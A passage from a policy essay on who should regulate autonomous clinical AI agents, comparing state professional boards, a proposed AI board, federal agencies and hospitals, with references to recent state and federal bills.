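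Nonalgorithmic notes that the bill condemns rules written for the economic benefit of professions, yet its own damages cap, voting rule and insurance provisions plainly benefit AI companies. That seems right. Dentists in North Carolina could use their board majority to keep out competitors. Under this bill, four votes friendly to AI companies could block safety rules, and antitrust law probably couldn't correct that, because a board that declines to adopt a rule doesn't restrain anyone's trade.

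The medical boards have since begun to organise. In 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) formed a working group on AI, focusing particularly on tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* lists the group's tasks, including reviewing the evidence and the states' sandboxes, finding gaps in regulation and drafting recommendations or model guidelines. Its members include boards, outside experts and "key stakeholders". In July, 11 groups, including Public Citizen (2026), urged the FSMB to have boards oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety.

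On 8 December the federation called for tighter oversight and doctor-level standards (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Its recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them. The Cicero bill also measures AI against a competent human provider, so the two sides are close on the standard but disagree about who should decide whether a system has met it.

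### States license people, and Washington approves products

American states have licensed professions since the nineteenth century, and in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) the Supreme Court upheld their power to license doctors. Congress regulates products that cross state lines, but it has told the FDA not to interfere when a doctor chooses to use a legally marketed device on her own patient.

Federal and state law both govern prescribing. Federal law decides which drugs require a prescription, which must come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, in practice by a state. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the House in January 2025, would add AI to the definition of such a practitioner. An AI system would qualify only if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Doctronic's service would not currently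 qualify because the FDA has not reviewed it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

An AI agent is both a product and something that does a practitioner's work. The Cicero Institute separates federal control of the code from state control of the service, but that distinction is hard to maintain in practice. If a state orders a company to make its agent stop at any mention of swelling, the state is regulating the service by requiring a change in the code.

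State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026 (Manatt Health, *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*, 2026). By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). The total will be higher, because California adopted more than 20 AI laws around the start of October, three of them important for health care (Reed Smith, *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*). The figures for 2025 were similar, with over 250 bills and 33 laws in 21 states by the end of September (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker Q3 Update*, 2025).

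Few of these laws set rules on who may practise. Many require chatbots to disclose that they are software or limit how insurers use AI to refuse claims. By Manatt's mid-year count, seven of 46 bills on AI in clinical care had passed, and none of the roughly 20 on liability had.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it found too burdensome, and in April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's broad AI law. Colorado replaced that law with a much narrower one in May. A bipartisan draft bill published in June, the Great American AI Act, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate how the models are used. Under the bill, a state could still forbid clinics to let a model set doses, but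 perhaps could not tell the developer how to train it.

Federal payments also affect how medicine is practised. A Medicare programme that began in July pays companies at most $180–$360 a year for each patient whose chronic condition they manage with technology. Manatt expects companies to rely heavily on AI at that price. The agency behind the programme has not decided whether an AI agent may practise medicine, but its rates make it difficult for companies to pay for many hours of human work.

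Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, told Tanner that technology companies facing different rules in each of the 50 states might decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Wyoming has fewer doctors to spare than California, so the states that would benefit most from a good agent might be the last to get one.

### Comparing the possible rule-makers

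| Who sets the limits | What it knows | Who may have too much influence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional board | The work and how it goes wrong | Professionals who compete with AI | Slow to write rules, quick to act on a complaint |
| New AI board | Depends on its members | AI companies, or the governor who appoints it | Untested |
| Federal agency | Testing products | Manufacturers, whose fees help to pay for reviews | Slow, but one decision covers the country |
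| Hospital, firm or school | Its own patients, clients or pupils | Managers who want to save on staff | Can switch an agent off the same day |

Professional boards are the best judges of what can go wrong in a conversation like Mrs Duarte's, as Utah's board members showed when they raised drug risks. They know much less about how language models fail or how to design tests for them, and their members lose work if AI does well. They can also be slow, as California's state bar has been with its AI rules.

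A new AI board could bring engineers and clinicians together, but nobody yet knows whether it would be more independent. That would depend on its membership and voting rules, as the Cicero bill shows. Companies also have more money and more at stake in its decisions than most patients do, and the public may take little interest in an obscure board.

A federal agency would spare developers from applying separately in 50 states and could pool reports of harm from all of them. The FDA is used to demanding evidence from manufacturers but has little experience judging practitioners. A mistaken federal decision would also apply nationwide, with no stricter state to compare against.

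Hospitals, law firms and schools will set many of the limits whatever the law provides. For example, a hospital committee that sees its lab results are often missing can keep an agent away from decisions that depend on them. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI with Anderson's coalition in September 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that the commission also plans a voluntary certification, open to more than 22,000 organisations. That could help a large hospital, but a clinic with one doctor has no committee. The employer that chooses the agent is also usually the one that saves on wages. Patients seldom learn which agent their clinic uses, and even more rarely have a say in the choice, whereas parents in New York could push back when their school district proposed wide use of AI.

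These bodies could share the work. Federal reviewers could test the system before sale and collect reports of harm. Each state could decide what the system may do for patients, and each clinic could choose among the permitted tasks. Clinicians should advise the state's decision-makers and give their reasons in public, but neither clinicians nor AI companies should hold enough votes to pass or block a rule alone. Tightening a rule should take the same majority as loosening it.

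Limits that create paid work for a profession also need an expiry date. A state could require doctors to read every lisinopril renewal for one year and publish how many dangerous ones they stopped, including planted test cases. If the doctors caught cases like Mrs Duarte's that the agent had missed, the state would have good reason to renew the rule. If the agent stopped the dangerous renewals itself and the doctors caught no others, the rule would lapse and patients would no longer pay for the extra reading.
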